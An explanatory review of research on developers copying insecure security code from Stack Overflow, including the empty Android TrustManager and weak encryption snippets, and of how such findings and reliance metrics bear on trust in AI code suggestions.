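# What developer copy-paste behaviour predicts about trust in AI code suggestions

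## Copied code, AI suggestions and how trust is measured

Programmers routinely use code they did not write. Some of it comes in packaged libraries and some in snippets, which are short pieces of code, often only a few lines, that a person or an AI system offers to solve a particular problem. For years most snippets came from other people through websites, but AI systems now supply a great many. With snippets from either source, the developer has to decide whether to put the code into a program that other people will run, and some of that code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

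Researchers have studied insecure copying from websites since at least 2013, and their findings may help predict how developers treat AI-generated code. How well they predict this depends partly on how researchers measure trust, because studies use the word for several things that often don't occur together.

### Where the snippets come from

The best-known source of human-written snippets is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. Users vote questions and answers up or down and comment beneath them. Code appears in its own block, so copying it takes only a few keystrokes. In March 2016, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues downloaded all 29.5 million posts on the site for *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017). About 64% of the answers to questions about Android contained at least one snippet.

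Developers now ask few questions on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, counted 207,169 new questions in March 2014, Stack Overflow's best month, and 969 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by nearly half, to 109,120, when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot account for the whole decline. In an October 2026 post, summarised in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company replied that people still use the knowledge but reach it by other routes. This has some merit, because the company sells its archive as data for improving AI systems, so an old answer may well reach a developer through a model.

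The oldest common form of AI coding assistant is the completion tool, which shows a suggested continuation in grey as the developer types and inserts it when they press a key. With a chat assistant, the developer describes the problem, reads a reply that mixes explanation and code, and copies the useful part. An agent takes on a whole task, editing files and running commands itself, and the developer may or may not look at the result afterwards. *Survey Questions*, the questionnaire from the software delivery research programme DORA, describes agent mode as AI "possibly making changes without direct oversight".

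The share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *agents on a leash agentic ai remains mostly monitored at work* (2026). The agent figures come from two different surveys, so some of the increase may reflect who answered.

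Developers have less opportunity to decide whether to use each piece of code as they move from web copying to completions to agents. Someone who copies from a web page has to select the code, paste it and usually rename a few things to make it fit. Accepting a completion takes one keystroke. An agent may add dozens of snippets to a project without requiring individual approval for any of them.

### A snippet that works and is insecure

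One famous snippet shows why this decision is hard. TLS, which older papers call SSL, encrypts the traffic between a phone app and its server and checks that the app has reached the right server. For that check, the server presents a certificate, a file that ties its name to an encryption key and is signed by an authority the phone already trusts.

On Android, a component called a TrustManager inspects the certificate. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University says an app should verify that the name on the certificate matches the address, that a trusted authority signed it, that the signature is correct, and that the certificate has not expired.

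Android lets developers replace the standard TrustManager with their own. The insecure snippet does this but leaves the methods empty. One of them, `checkServerTrusted`, should throw an exception if a certificate is bad and return normally if it is good. An empty method always returns normally, so every certificate passes, including expired ones and ones made by an attacker. OWASP's *MASTG DEMO 0054*, a worked example from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses the same empty method to show how an app loses certificate validation altogether.

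Suppose a customer opens such an app in a café where an attacker controls the Wi-Fi. The attacker's laptop answers in place of the bank's server and presents its own certificate. The app accepts it and sets up an encrypted connection to the laptop. The laptop decrypts what arrives, keeps a copy of the password, then re-encrypts the data and sends it to the real bank over a second connection. The bank's replies travel back the same way, so the customer sees the correct balance.

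Everything looks fine to the developer too, because the app connects, data arrives and the traffic is encrypted. The insecure version often works better in testing than the secure one. Many test servers use a self-signed certificate, one that the server's owner signed because it is free. A proper TrustManager rejects that certificate with an error, which goes away when the developer pastes in the empty one.

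Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, interviewed 14 developers whose apps handled SSL connections insecurely. Five had switched off certificate validation to get past a test server and forgotten to switch it back on before release. Two of the five did not see the problem even after the researchers explained it. One of those two had recorded his app's traffic with Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network packets, and found no readable text. The recording showed that the app encrypted its data, but it could not show that the app would also send that data to an impostor server. To find the flaw, he would have had to impersonate the server himself.

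Another developer remembered only that the forum had promised the code would make self-signed certificates work, which it did.

Android Developers, Google's documentation site, recommends a configuration file that safely handles test and debug connections without a custom TrustManager. Developers could find quicker solutions online, but Fischer and colleagues found that none of the custom TrustManagers in their hand-labelled set of Stack Overflow answers did any checking. One of these, which was empty, appeared in 180,388 Android apps.

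### Trust, reliance and confidence

A developer who pastes in that TrustManager may think highly of the site it came from. She may instead doubt the site but be facing a release deadline, or she may be sure that she would notice a bad answer. Each of these explanations would call for a different remedy.

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, control rooms and other automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help somebody reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Lee and See drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to action, though other factors can interfere along the way. An operator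 may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, and a developer may trust her AI assistant but type a two-line function herself because that is faster.

In Lee and See's terms, surveys measure trust, and records of accepting, copying and editing measure reliance. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), which surveyed recent work in the field, found that software engineering papers rarely define trust and tend to equate it with the likelihood of accepting generated code. That usage rules out developers trusting AI code less each year while accepting more of it, which is possible if trust and reliance are separate.

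In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. They concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so applying this conclusion to professional programmers is only a reasonable guess.

Lee and See also distinguished calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system matches its capability, from resolution, which is how finely that trust distinguishes between more and less capable performance. A developer's trust can be well calibrated but have low resolution if she knows that about a third of an assistant's suggestions are bad but can't tell which ones.

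Confidence in one's own code is different again. It is the developer's belief that the finished program is right, whoever wrote the lines. The experiment in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured how people assessed their own performance and how they used AI advice, on the idea that overestimating one's competence can lead to poor use of the advice. In programming, an overconfident developer also has little reason to recheck code she is sure is secure.

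### Counting what developers accept

Four quantities make these ideas measurable. Take a set of suggestions that experts have already sorted into sound and flawed.

$$\text{Over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{flawed suggestions accepted}}{\text{all flawed suggestions}}$$

$$\text{Under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{sound suggestions rejected}}{\text{all sound suggestions}}$$

$$\text{Discrimination} = \frac{\text{sound suggestions accepted}}{\text{all sound suggestions}} - \frac{\text{flawed suggestions accepted}}{\text{all flawed suggestions}}$$

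$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{\text{own solutions believed secure}}{\text{all own solutions}} - \frac{\text{own solutions that are secure}}{\text{all own solutions}}$$

Automation research described the first two earlier, as misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse was the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew followed a broken navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. For disuse, they described paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

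The share of sound suggestions accepted is one minus the under-reliance rate, so discrimination equals one minus the under-reliance rate minus the over-reliance rate. It is 100 points for a developer who accepts every sound suggestion and no flawed ones, and zero for one who accepts suggestions at random. It can fall below zero if flawed code is more attractive than sound code, which is plausible when the flawed version is shorter and makes an error message disappear.

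Overconfidence is a difference between averages. If a developer writes ten solutions and believes nine are secure, but only five are, her overconfidence is 40 percentage points. If she believes five are secure and five are, it is zero, even if they are not the same five.

Now take 100 suggestions, 60 of them sound and 40 flawed, and one developer in three situations.

| Situation | Sound accepted (of 60) | Flawed accepted (of 40) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination | Flawed share of accepted code |
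|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54 | 36 | 90% | 10% | 0 | 40% |
| After a general warning | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 40% |
| After a targeted check | 51 | 12 | 30% | 15% | 55 points | 19% |

At first the developer accepts nine in ten suggestions, whether sound or flawed. Then somebody warns her that AI code is often insecure, and she becomes more careful. She accepts 16 fewer flawed suggestions, and over-reliance falls by 40 points, but she also rejects 24 more sound ones. That 24 to 16 split matches the 60 to 40 mix of sound and flawed suggestions she started with, so she could have done as well by discarding suggestions at random. Her average acceptance is now closer to the true share of sound code, so in Lee and See's terms her calibration has arguably improved, with no gain in resolution.

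The targeted check might be a tool that flags any TrustManager with an empty method. It stops 24 flaws, but she also loses three sound suggestions.

This gives a test for any intervention meant to make developers safer, such as a warning, label, scanner or new review step. The test compares how often developers accept sound suggestions with how often they accept flawed ones, before and after the intervention, to see whether the gap widens. If both rates fall together, the intervention has made people use the tool less. That can still be worthwhile where one bad snippet would expose every customer's password, even if avoiding it means losing 24 good ones. But it should not be counted as better judgement, and the effect will last only as long as developers stay cautious.

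Many studies do not report enough to apply the test. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that research often examines the two halves of appropriate reliance separately. In a trial that shows people only flawed suggestions, the general warning would look like a clear success.

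The most common measure in the review, the accuracy of the final decision, has a different weakness because it depends on how good the suggestions are. In the example, a developer who accepts every suggestion makes the right call 60% of the time. If the assistant improves until 90 of its 100 suggestions are sound, she makes the right call 90% of the time, even though she is no better at judging them.

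Some researchers prefer a stricter design, in which people give their own answer, see the advice, then decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* measures the outcome with two ratios: how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the advice was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong. A plain acceptance rate, by contrast, does not distinguish a developer who rejected a suggestion because she spotted a flaw from one who had simply planned to do something else. But developers mostly ask for code because they do not yet have a solution, so there is often no first answer to compare. Acceptance rates are therefore the more natural measure for copied and generated code, despite that ambiguity.

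These measures need a fair amount of data. With 60 sound and 40 flawed suggestions and acceptance near one half, the standard error of one developer's discrimination is about ten percentage points, so a change of that size in a single person means little. Agents make measurement harder, because a developer who approves a change across twelve files makes one decision about many snippets, and the analyst has to choose what counts as a suggestion.

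Researchers also have to choose what counts as a flawed suggestion. The TrustManager snippet compiles, connects and does what the person asking wanted. If researchers score suggestions by whether they work, the snippet counts as sound, and a developer who rejects it counts as under-relying on the AI.

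## Tracing insecure snippets from Stack Overflow into shipped software

Fischer and colleagues tried to measure how much insecure code from Stack Overflow ends up in software that people install. They searched 1.3 million Android apps for security code that matched snippets on the site and found a match in 15.4% of them. They also found an empty TrustManager in 180,388 apps. Whether 15.4% of apps actually contain copied code depends on what the researchers counted as a match.

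### How the search worked

Fischer and colleagues extracted the code blocks from the Stack Overflow posts tagged "android" (818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers) and kept only snippets that call security libraries, such as those for encryption, certificates and secure connections. A plain text search would not have worked, because a snippet often lacks the line that shows which library a class comes from. Android and Java each have a class called `Base64`, for example. A tool called JavaBaker instead infers the likely library from the methods that the snippet calls. This left 3,834 distinct snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

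Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 answer snippets by hand and called in a third when they disagreed. They marked code as insecure only when it was plainly open to attack. They counted code as secure if it broke good practice without giving an attacker an easy way in, or if its safety depended on a value the developer would fill in later. Even under these lenient rules, 420 snippets (31%) were insecure. The secure group also included 342 snippets that used a security library for an unrelated purpose, and excluding them raises the insecure share to about 41%.

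The researchers then used the labelled snippets to train a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two groups of examples. It classified snippets only by their words and symbols, without analysing what the code did. In the best of five test runs, it flagged 72 snippets as insecure, 65 of them correctly, and missed another 19. The total across all 3,834 snippets was 1,161 insecure ones, which is more likely to be too low than too high.

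The last step was to look for the snippets in apps. Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, so the researchers could not simply compare text. They translated the snippets and the apps into the same intermediate code, though about a quarter of the snippets had too many errors to translate. For each method they then built a program dependency graph, which records which instructions use the results of which others, and boiled each connected part of the graph down to a list of counts, such as the number of method calls and field reads. To compare two lists, they paired up the counts, noted the smaller and the larger number in each pair, and worked out a version of Jaccard similarity:

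$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{\text{total of the smaller numbers}}{\text{total of the larger numbers}}$$

Suppose a snippet has 12 method calls, 6 field reads and 2 returns, and a method in an app has 12, 7 and 2. The score is 20/21, or 0.95, above the required 0.91. If the app's method had 9 field reads, the score would be 20/23, or 0.87, and the two would not match. To match, the app's method also had to contain every constant and every security-related method name in the snippet.

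The rule about constants makes some matches much better evidence of copying than others. Several snippets included made-up passwords such as "MyDifficultPassw", and an app with the same password almost certainly got it from the same place. A match on "AES" proves little, because anyone who encrypts data with the AES cipher in Java has to write that string.

The system could not match empty methods, because they have no graph and no constants to compare. Fischer and colleagues made an exception for TrustManagers: if an app had an empty method with one of the three TrustManager method names, such as `checkServerTrusted`, they counted it. This is a good way to find empty TrustManagers but a poor way to tell which were copied, because Java fixes those three names, and a developer who wrote an empty TrustManager without visiting Stack Overflow would have used the same ones.

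### One snippet accounts for most of the apps

Of the 1,305,820 free apps in the search, 200,672 contained a match, and 196,403 of those (97.9%) contained at least one insecure snippet. The empty TrustManager was in 180,388 apps, and the other insecure snippets together were in 43,941, with some apps containing both. By subtraction, 152,462 apps, or 78% of those with insecure code, had the empty TrustManager as their only insecure match. Excluding that snippet lowers the share of all apps with an insecure match from 15.0% to 3.4%.

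The 97.9% figure also mostly reflects one kind of code. The table lists the hand-labelled answers alongside the apps, and an app can appear in more than one row.

| Type of code | Answer snippets labelled insecure | Apps matching insecure code | Apps matching secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (TLS) | 277 of 431 | 183,268 | 441 |
| Symmetric encryption | 159 of 189 | 21,239 | 19,452 |
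| Random numbers | 29 of 30 | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Asymmetric encryption | 13 of 59 | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 of 392 | 14 | 4,012 |
| Digital signatures | 0 of 279 | 0 | 15 |

When the Stack Overflow answers on a topic were mostly secure, the matching code in apps was too. Hashing is the clearest case, with 14 insecure apps and 4,012 secure ones. Symmetric encryption fits this pattern less well, since 84% of the answer snippets were insecure but only about half of the matches were. One snippet dominates this category too, matching 18,000 apps. It uses AES in ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of output and so leaves patterns visible.

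This pattern would appear if developers copied whatever the site offered, but also if programmers in general find certificates hard and hashing easy and make the same mistakes in their Stack Overflow answers as in their apps.

### Did the code come from Stack Overflow?

An app can contain code that matches a Stack Overflow snippet for several reasons. The developer may have copied it from the site, or written it first and then posted it there in a question. Both copies may also come from another source, such as a tutorial. Apps also bundle third-party libraries, so one library with an empty TrustManager would put that code into every app that uses the library, perhaps without any of those apps' developers seeing it.

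Of the 183,268 apps with insecure TLS code, 182,659 matched code in a question and only 22,040 matched code in an answer. People usually copy solutions from answers, and they often put their own code in a question when it isn't working. Taken at face value, the numbers suggest that much of the code went from apps to Stack Overflow, which is a serious problem for tracing snippets in the other direction.

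But the matching rule may explain the gap just as well. A snippet counted as a match only if every method in it appeared in the app. A question showing only the bare TrustManager would match any app that had an empty one, while an answer that also showed how to set up the connection would match only apps with the same set-up code. That could explain why few answers matched, even though 156 of the hand-labelled answer snippets contained an empty TrustManager. So the split between questions and answers is weak evidence in either direction.

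Fischer and colleagues accept that a third platform could have supplied the code to both Stack Overflow and the apps, but they think it unlikely because Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind and developers relied on it for security problems. They also found that snippets with more views turned up in more apps. The site's popularity makes copying likely in general, but we can't tell from it how many of these particular matches are copies. The link with views is not very strong evidence either, because a common problem brings many visitors to a question and leads many developers to write the same code on their own.

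It is also hard to tell whether code in open-source projects came from Stack Overflow. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018) searched about 130,000 GitHub projects for 100 outdated snippets. They found 102 possible copies, only two of which credited Stack Overflow. One method appeared in two projects, and they could not tell whether it had come from Stack Overflow, another website or directly from Hadoop, an open-source project that also contains it. *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018), a survey of Stack Overflow users, reports that many snippets on the site originally came from open-source projects.

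Dates can rule out some of the false matches. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution* (2024), Jallow, Schilling and colleagues compared 1.5 million snippets with 11,479 popular GitHub projects. GitHub records when each line entered a project, so they discarded any snippet posted after the project already had the code. That left 17,694 of the 102,236 matching stretches of code, about one in six, with no possible source among the snippets. Some of these could still have come from older posts outside the sample. Even so, one in six is a large share, and Fischer and colleagues matched apps with posts without checking which came first.

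Some developers paste the address of a Stack Overflow answer into their code as a comment, which is better evidence of copying than dates are. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) looked only at answers that GitHub files linked to in this way. After removing duplicates, they reviewed 2,056 C++ snippets by hand, which took 868 hours, and found 99 vulnerable ones in 69 answers.

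One of these comes from an answer with more than 174,000 views that shows how to generate a random string. The code picks characters from a list of 62 letters and digits, but it also counts the invisible marker that C++ stores at the end of the list as a 63rd choice. Every so often it picks the marker, and programs that read the string treat it as ending there. The snippet also never sets a starting value for the random number generator, so the output is not really random. A developer who tried it a few times would probably see nothing wrong, but it would be unsafe for generating passwords.

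Verdi and colleagues found 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 vulnerable answers. In their abstract, they describe this as 2,859 projects reusing the vulnerable code, which overstates the result. A link shows that the developer knew of the answer, but the file may contain a different version of the code or only the idea behind it. When the researchers searched the linked files for the flaws, they found 287 likely cases. The most commonly linked type of flaw, an infinite loop, had 1,539 links but only four confirmed cases.

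There are also reasons to be careful with the 99 snippets. The three reviewers agreed only modestly before discussion, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled disputed cases by majority vote in a larger group. The most frequent label, "bad coding practices", covers code that may not be exploitable by itself. Developers who credit their sources may also be more careful than those who don't. In a survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, about half of the respondents had copied from Stack Overflow without crediting it.

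Still, the direction of copying is fairly clear for these files, because the developer recorded where the code came from. There is therefore good evidence that insecure code gets from Stack Overflow into real software. The evidence for how widespread this is is much weaker, and the 15.4% figure for Android is best read as the share of apps whose security code resembles something on the site.

### Popularity, warnings and repetition

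Stack Overflow readers can judge an answer's quality from clues such as its score, views and comments. Fischer and colleagues ranked the insecure snippets by the number of apps they appeared in, then compared the top and bottom quarters. Snippets from answers averaged 11,915 views in the top quarter and 7,805 in the bottom, while their scores were closer, at 7.2 and 6.4. Snippets from questions showed the same pattern, with about twice as many views in the top quarter.

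Insecure snippets with a security warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one. Even the empty TrustManager had warnings beneath it. This doesn't by itself show that warnings have no effect, or that they attract attention to bad code.

Researchers can't tell how security warnings affect copying without knowing which developers saw them. Insecure Stack Overflow answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, against 10,001 for those without, so warnings tend to appear where there are more people to write them and more people to copy the code. Many developers may also have copied the code before the warning existed. In the projects that Jallow and colleagues studied most closely, the first security warning came on average 1,060 days after the insecure code entered the project.

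In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined whether the clues on Stack Overflow help a careful reader pick the secure answer for Java. They collected security-related code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form, and labelled the answers containing it as secure or insecure. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. For TLS the share was 70%.

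The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, and about twice as many views. These averages alone don't show that the community prefers insecure code, because a few very popular posts can raise an average a lot. Chen and colleagues also compared the ranks of the answers, which limits the effect of such posts, and found no significant difference in score (p = 0.97). The difference in views was significant but tiny (Cliff's delta = 0.10), so a randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55% of the time.

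A high score does not reliably show whether an answer is secure. Neither does acceptance by the person who asked the question, since 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same as in the whole sample. Users with high reputation scores did only a little better, with about a third of their answers insecure.

Readers might also trust code because they keep seeing it. Chen and colleagues found that groups of near-identical insecure snippets had 3.8 members on average, against 3.0 for secure groups. This difference is also small (Cliff's delta 0.13). The largest insecure group contained 32 versions of code that accepts every certificate, and askers had accepted 13 of them as the solution. Only one of the 32 answers warned against using the code in production, and six had a comment about the vulnerability. A developer who looked at several of these answers would have seen apparent agreement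 among experts and usually no mention of a problem.

Some of this repetition comes from individual users. Chen and colleagues found 109 people who had posted the same code in more than one answer, and 49 of them had repeated insecure code. One user with a high reputation posted nine insecure snippets, seven with an outdated version of TLS and two that trusted every certificate. The researchers saw no sign that anybody meant harm. They blame the points system, which gives an author ten points for each upvote on an answer, whether or not the answer is new. In a sample of 103 repeated pairs, 46 did not directly answer the question.

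Answerers also post insecure code when questioners ask for it. One user posted two almost identical encryption snippets, one using the weak ECB mode and one using a mode that the researchers counted as secure. Each questioner had asked for the mode they received, and the user did not tell the one who wanted ECB that it was a poor choice.

### Copies rarely change, and neither do the originals

A snippet pasted into a project keeps no link to the page it came from. Software libraries usually have version numbers, and tools can alert developers when a new release fixes a vulnerability, but pasted code has no version number and triggers no such alerts.

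One case from Jallow and colleagues shows how long insecure code can stay in a project. In August 2009, somebody posted a Stack Overflow answer with Java code for handling XML, a common format for structured data. The author revised it in February 2011, and in January 2012 the code entered Lucene-Solr, a widely used open-source search project. Years later, a commenter pointed out that the code could let an attacker read confidential data through a specially written XML file. The answer was fixed in March 2021, about nine years after the project had taken the code, but Lucene-Solr still had the old version when the researchers checked.

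To look for such cases systematically, Jallow and colleagues compared the full history of each snippet with the history of each project. They found 2,405 outdated snippet versions in 2,109 projects and concluded that developers did not follow changes on Stack Overflow. Most of the missed changes were unrelated to security, but the researchers confirmed a missed security fix for 26 snippet versions, which affected 43 projects. These projects had an average of 1,085 forks each, so the number of affected programs is probably larger.

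The figure of 43 out of 2,109 counts only missed fixes, so it leaves out insecure copies whose originals were never corrected. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) traced 2,370 of the snippets labelled by Fischer and colleagues to their original posts, including 687 that the earlier team had marked as insecure. Nine of those 687 became secure between 2016 and 2023. For cryptographic code, then, old copies remain insecure mainly because hardly anybody corrected the originals.

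Jallow and Bugiel could not repeat the search of Android apps because parts of the original software, including JavaBaker, no longer run. They counted 24,767 newer answers on the same kinds of topic and think the number of insecure snippets has probably grown. This is a guess based on the posts' tags, since they had no way to label the new code.

The replication was more successful for an earlier study of C and C++, which had found that 69% of snippets with security weaknesses had never changed. In a newer copy of the data, the figure was 80.6%, though some of the increase may come from using a newer version of the detection tool. For Python, by contrast, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer was 18.1% in the original study and 4.9% in the replication. A result about Stack Overflow may therefore hold only for one language and one period, although the cryptographic snippets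 have been remarkably stable.

Verdi and colleagues found that flawed code was corrected slightly more often in projects than in the original posts. Of the 287 GitHub files that seemed to contain it, developers had corrected 34 (12%) and left 253 vulnerable. In one corrected file, the programmer had added a check on the length of the data and a comment explaining it.

### What developers thought they were doing

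Evidence of this kind shows where code has spread and how long it stays there, but it shows much less about why. An app with an empty TrustManager may come from a developer who thought the code was safe, or from one who knew it wasn't and meant to remove it before release. Fahl and colleagues interviewed both kinds of developer, and their apps would look the same to a search program.

Verdi and colleagues reported 174 problems to the developers, each with an explanation of the flaw, an example attack and a suggested fix. They received 15 replies. None of the developers who replied disputed that the code was vulnerable. Two said they had fixed it, and eight had decided to keep it on the grounds that their program would never be exposed to the internet, so nobody could exploit the flaw.

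The researchers call this a dangerous assumption, because others can reuse any piece of code in a different setting. Their concern is fair, especially on a site that exists for sharing code. But the eight developers had read a detailed warning before deciding, and their decision may have been reasonable for a small private tool. In a count of vulnerable files, they can't be distinguished from developers who had never heard of the problem. Because 159 reports went unanswered, we can't say which group is larger.

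The search results also cannot give an over-reliance rate, because they show roughly which flawed snippets developers accepted but not which ones they saw and rejected. A developer who notices the flaw in an insecure answer and closes the page leaves no trace in any app.

View counts don't show what share of readers copied an answer. If an answer has 10,000 views and its code appears in 100 apps, it does not follow that 1% of readers copied it. Some visitors came back several times, some were only curious, and some used the code in company software that researchers cannot search. Measuring how well developers discriminate between secure and insecure answers requires the copying rate for both kinds. For either measurement, researchers have to record what developers looked at as well as what they kept.

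## Experiments with copied answers and the four predictions they give

In a laboratory, researchers can record which pages a developer opens and which code she keeps, and they can decide which sources she may use. In searches of finished apps, the developers chose their own sources, so a link between Stack Overflow and insecure code might only mean that hurried or inexperienced people use the site more. If researchers assign the sources at random, those people should be spread about evenly across the groups, and a large difference between the groups' code probably comes from the source.

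### Four groups, four places to look

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, gave 54 Android developers, mostly students, an unfinished app that tracks where its user spends the day. One group could use only Google's official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, another only two books, and the last any source they liked. The developers did not choose their group. The researchers assigned them in rotation, which is slightly weaker than random assignment because a recruiter can work out which group comes next.

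Each developer had four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes per task. They had to connect to a server despite a certificate error, store a login and password on the phone, share part of the app with the same company's other apps, and make a button dial a number. Every task had a secure and an insecure solution, both of which worked. The researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure solution, and their instructions did not mention security.

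| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group got 67% of its tasks working and the documentation group 40%. The groups were almost the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 working but insecure solutions, while the documentation group produced 3 and left many more tasks unfinished. So the documentation group wrote less insecure code mostly because it got fewer tasks working.

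The last column is harder to interpret because the researchers scored security only for working solutions, and the source affected which tasks people got working. The documentation group may have finished mainly the tasks that are easy to do securely. Assigning the sources made the groups alike at the start, but it could not make their finished solutions comparable. Each group also had only 13 or 14 people, though the gap between Stack Overflow and the documentation was still statistically significant (p = 0.005). Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) calculated that their later three-group experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, needed 159 developers to detect a medium-sized difference reliably.

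Developers with a free choice of sources opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow. But as time ran out, they often pasted a Stack Overflow snippet, and their results looked more like those of the Stack Overflow group. Participants were most likely to call books and documentation correct, so they relied on a source they trusted less. The 14 participants with recent professional experience finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

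### When copying made code safer

Studies of password storage found the opposite. A website should run each password through a hash function, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, and store only the output. It should also add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that two people with the same password have different outputs. Repeating the calculation thousands of times slows down an attacker who is guessing passwords.

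*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) reported a study of 20 computer science students, and *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended it to 40. The students had up to eight hours to build the registration page for a social network. The researchers asked half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about the usability of programming tools. They logged everything the students copied and pasted.

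Of the 40 students, 12 stored passwords with at least some hashing, and all 12 were among the 17 who had pasted password-storage code. This doesn't show that pasting by itself makes code secure, because the researchers had asked 14 of the 17 for secure storage. Among the 20 students who got that request, 12 of the 14 who pasted succeeded, and all 6 who didn't paste failed. But six of these 20 never attempted security and blamed technical problems, so the comparison is partly between students who reached the security step and students who got stuck before it. Nobody wrote secure storage without pasting, so there is also no way to tell whether careful students would have done better on their own.

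The pages they copied from matter more. Nine of the 12 used pages with strong, current methods, and all nine scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' security scale. The other three had found outdated or weak examples. One copied from a 2013 tutorial that repeated the calculation 1,000 times, when the US standards body NIST recommended 10,000. Another merged code from four pages and scored 2. One of his examples required a salt but did not show how to make one, so he left the salt out.

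In the Android experiment, by contrast, half of the relevant Stack Overflow threads with usable code contained only insecure code. Those developers were trying to get rid of an error, while the students who copied well were looking for a secure way to store passwords because they had been asked for one.

A follow-up with freelancers supports the same point about sources. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up and hired 43 developers for a similar job. They traced 16 developers' security code to the web. Seven had copied bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are slow by design and suit passwords. Six had copied MD5, an old hash function that lets attackers test guesses quickly, and three had copied SHA-1 or ordinary encryption. The researchers could not rule out copying in the rest, so this shows only that copied password code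 can be good or bad. The client's request mattered here too. After excluding one freelancer who suspected a study, 13 of the 21 who were asked for secure storage hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked.

### Why developers paste insecure code

Some developers know that the code they copy is bad. One of Acar and colleagues' participants said "I know this is a very bad idea" and then used the snippet. Another remarked that nobody should do this in a real app, which is a reasonable excuse in a laboratory study. Participants thought aloud as they worked, but in 79% of tasks they never mentioned security. Only four used "secure" or "security" in a search.

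For *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), Bai, Akgul and Mazurek searched GitHub for projects containing insecure encryption code that matched Stack Overflow answers. They surveyed 133 of the projects' developers without telling them that their code might be insecure, then interviewed 15 and explained the flaw to each.

Of the 104 who gave a usable answer about how they judge code from forums, 20 said they run it and keep it if it works. About half described some check, such as reading the code closely or writing tests. But everyone in the sample had a project with an apparent flaw, so either these checks had missed it or the developers had not done them this time. One interviewee described his approach as "Just take, use, and go on." Twelve of the 15 interviewees said they had consulted forums for the project in question, and eight of those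 had not considered security when they did.

Others thought security was a job for a reviewer, a specialist team or an outside service. Seven interviewees said the flaw didn't matter in their project, and some may have been right. One sold a cheating program for a game and used encryption only to produce an identifier that would reveal shared subscriptions.

Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who use forums but avoid insecure code. We can't tell from their interviews whether such developers reason differently, or whether they have the same habits and happened to find better answers.

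### What developers believed about their code

Most of this research recorded what developers copied and how secure it was, but very little recorded what they believed. Acar and colleagues asked participants whether they were confident that their answers were right, but not how confident they were that the code was secure. Participants' confidence in their answers agreed moderately with whether the code worked (kappa = 0.55).

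The 2018 password study comes closer. Sixteen of the 40 students believed they had stored passwords securely, and 12 had if any hashing counts as secure, so overconfidence was 10 percentage points. If a solution needs 6 of the 7 points to pass, only nine students passed, and overconfidence rises to 17.5 percentage points. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an online test of Python encryption libraries in which participants wrongly rated 20% of the working solutions as secure.

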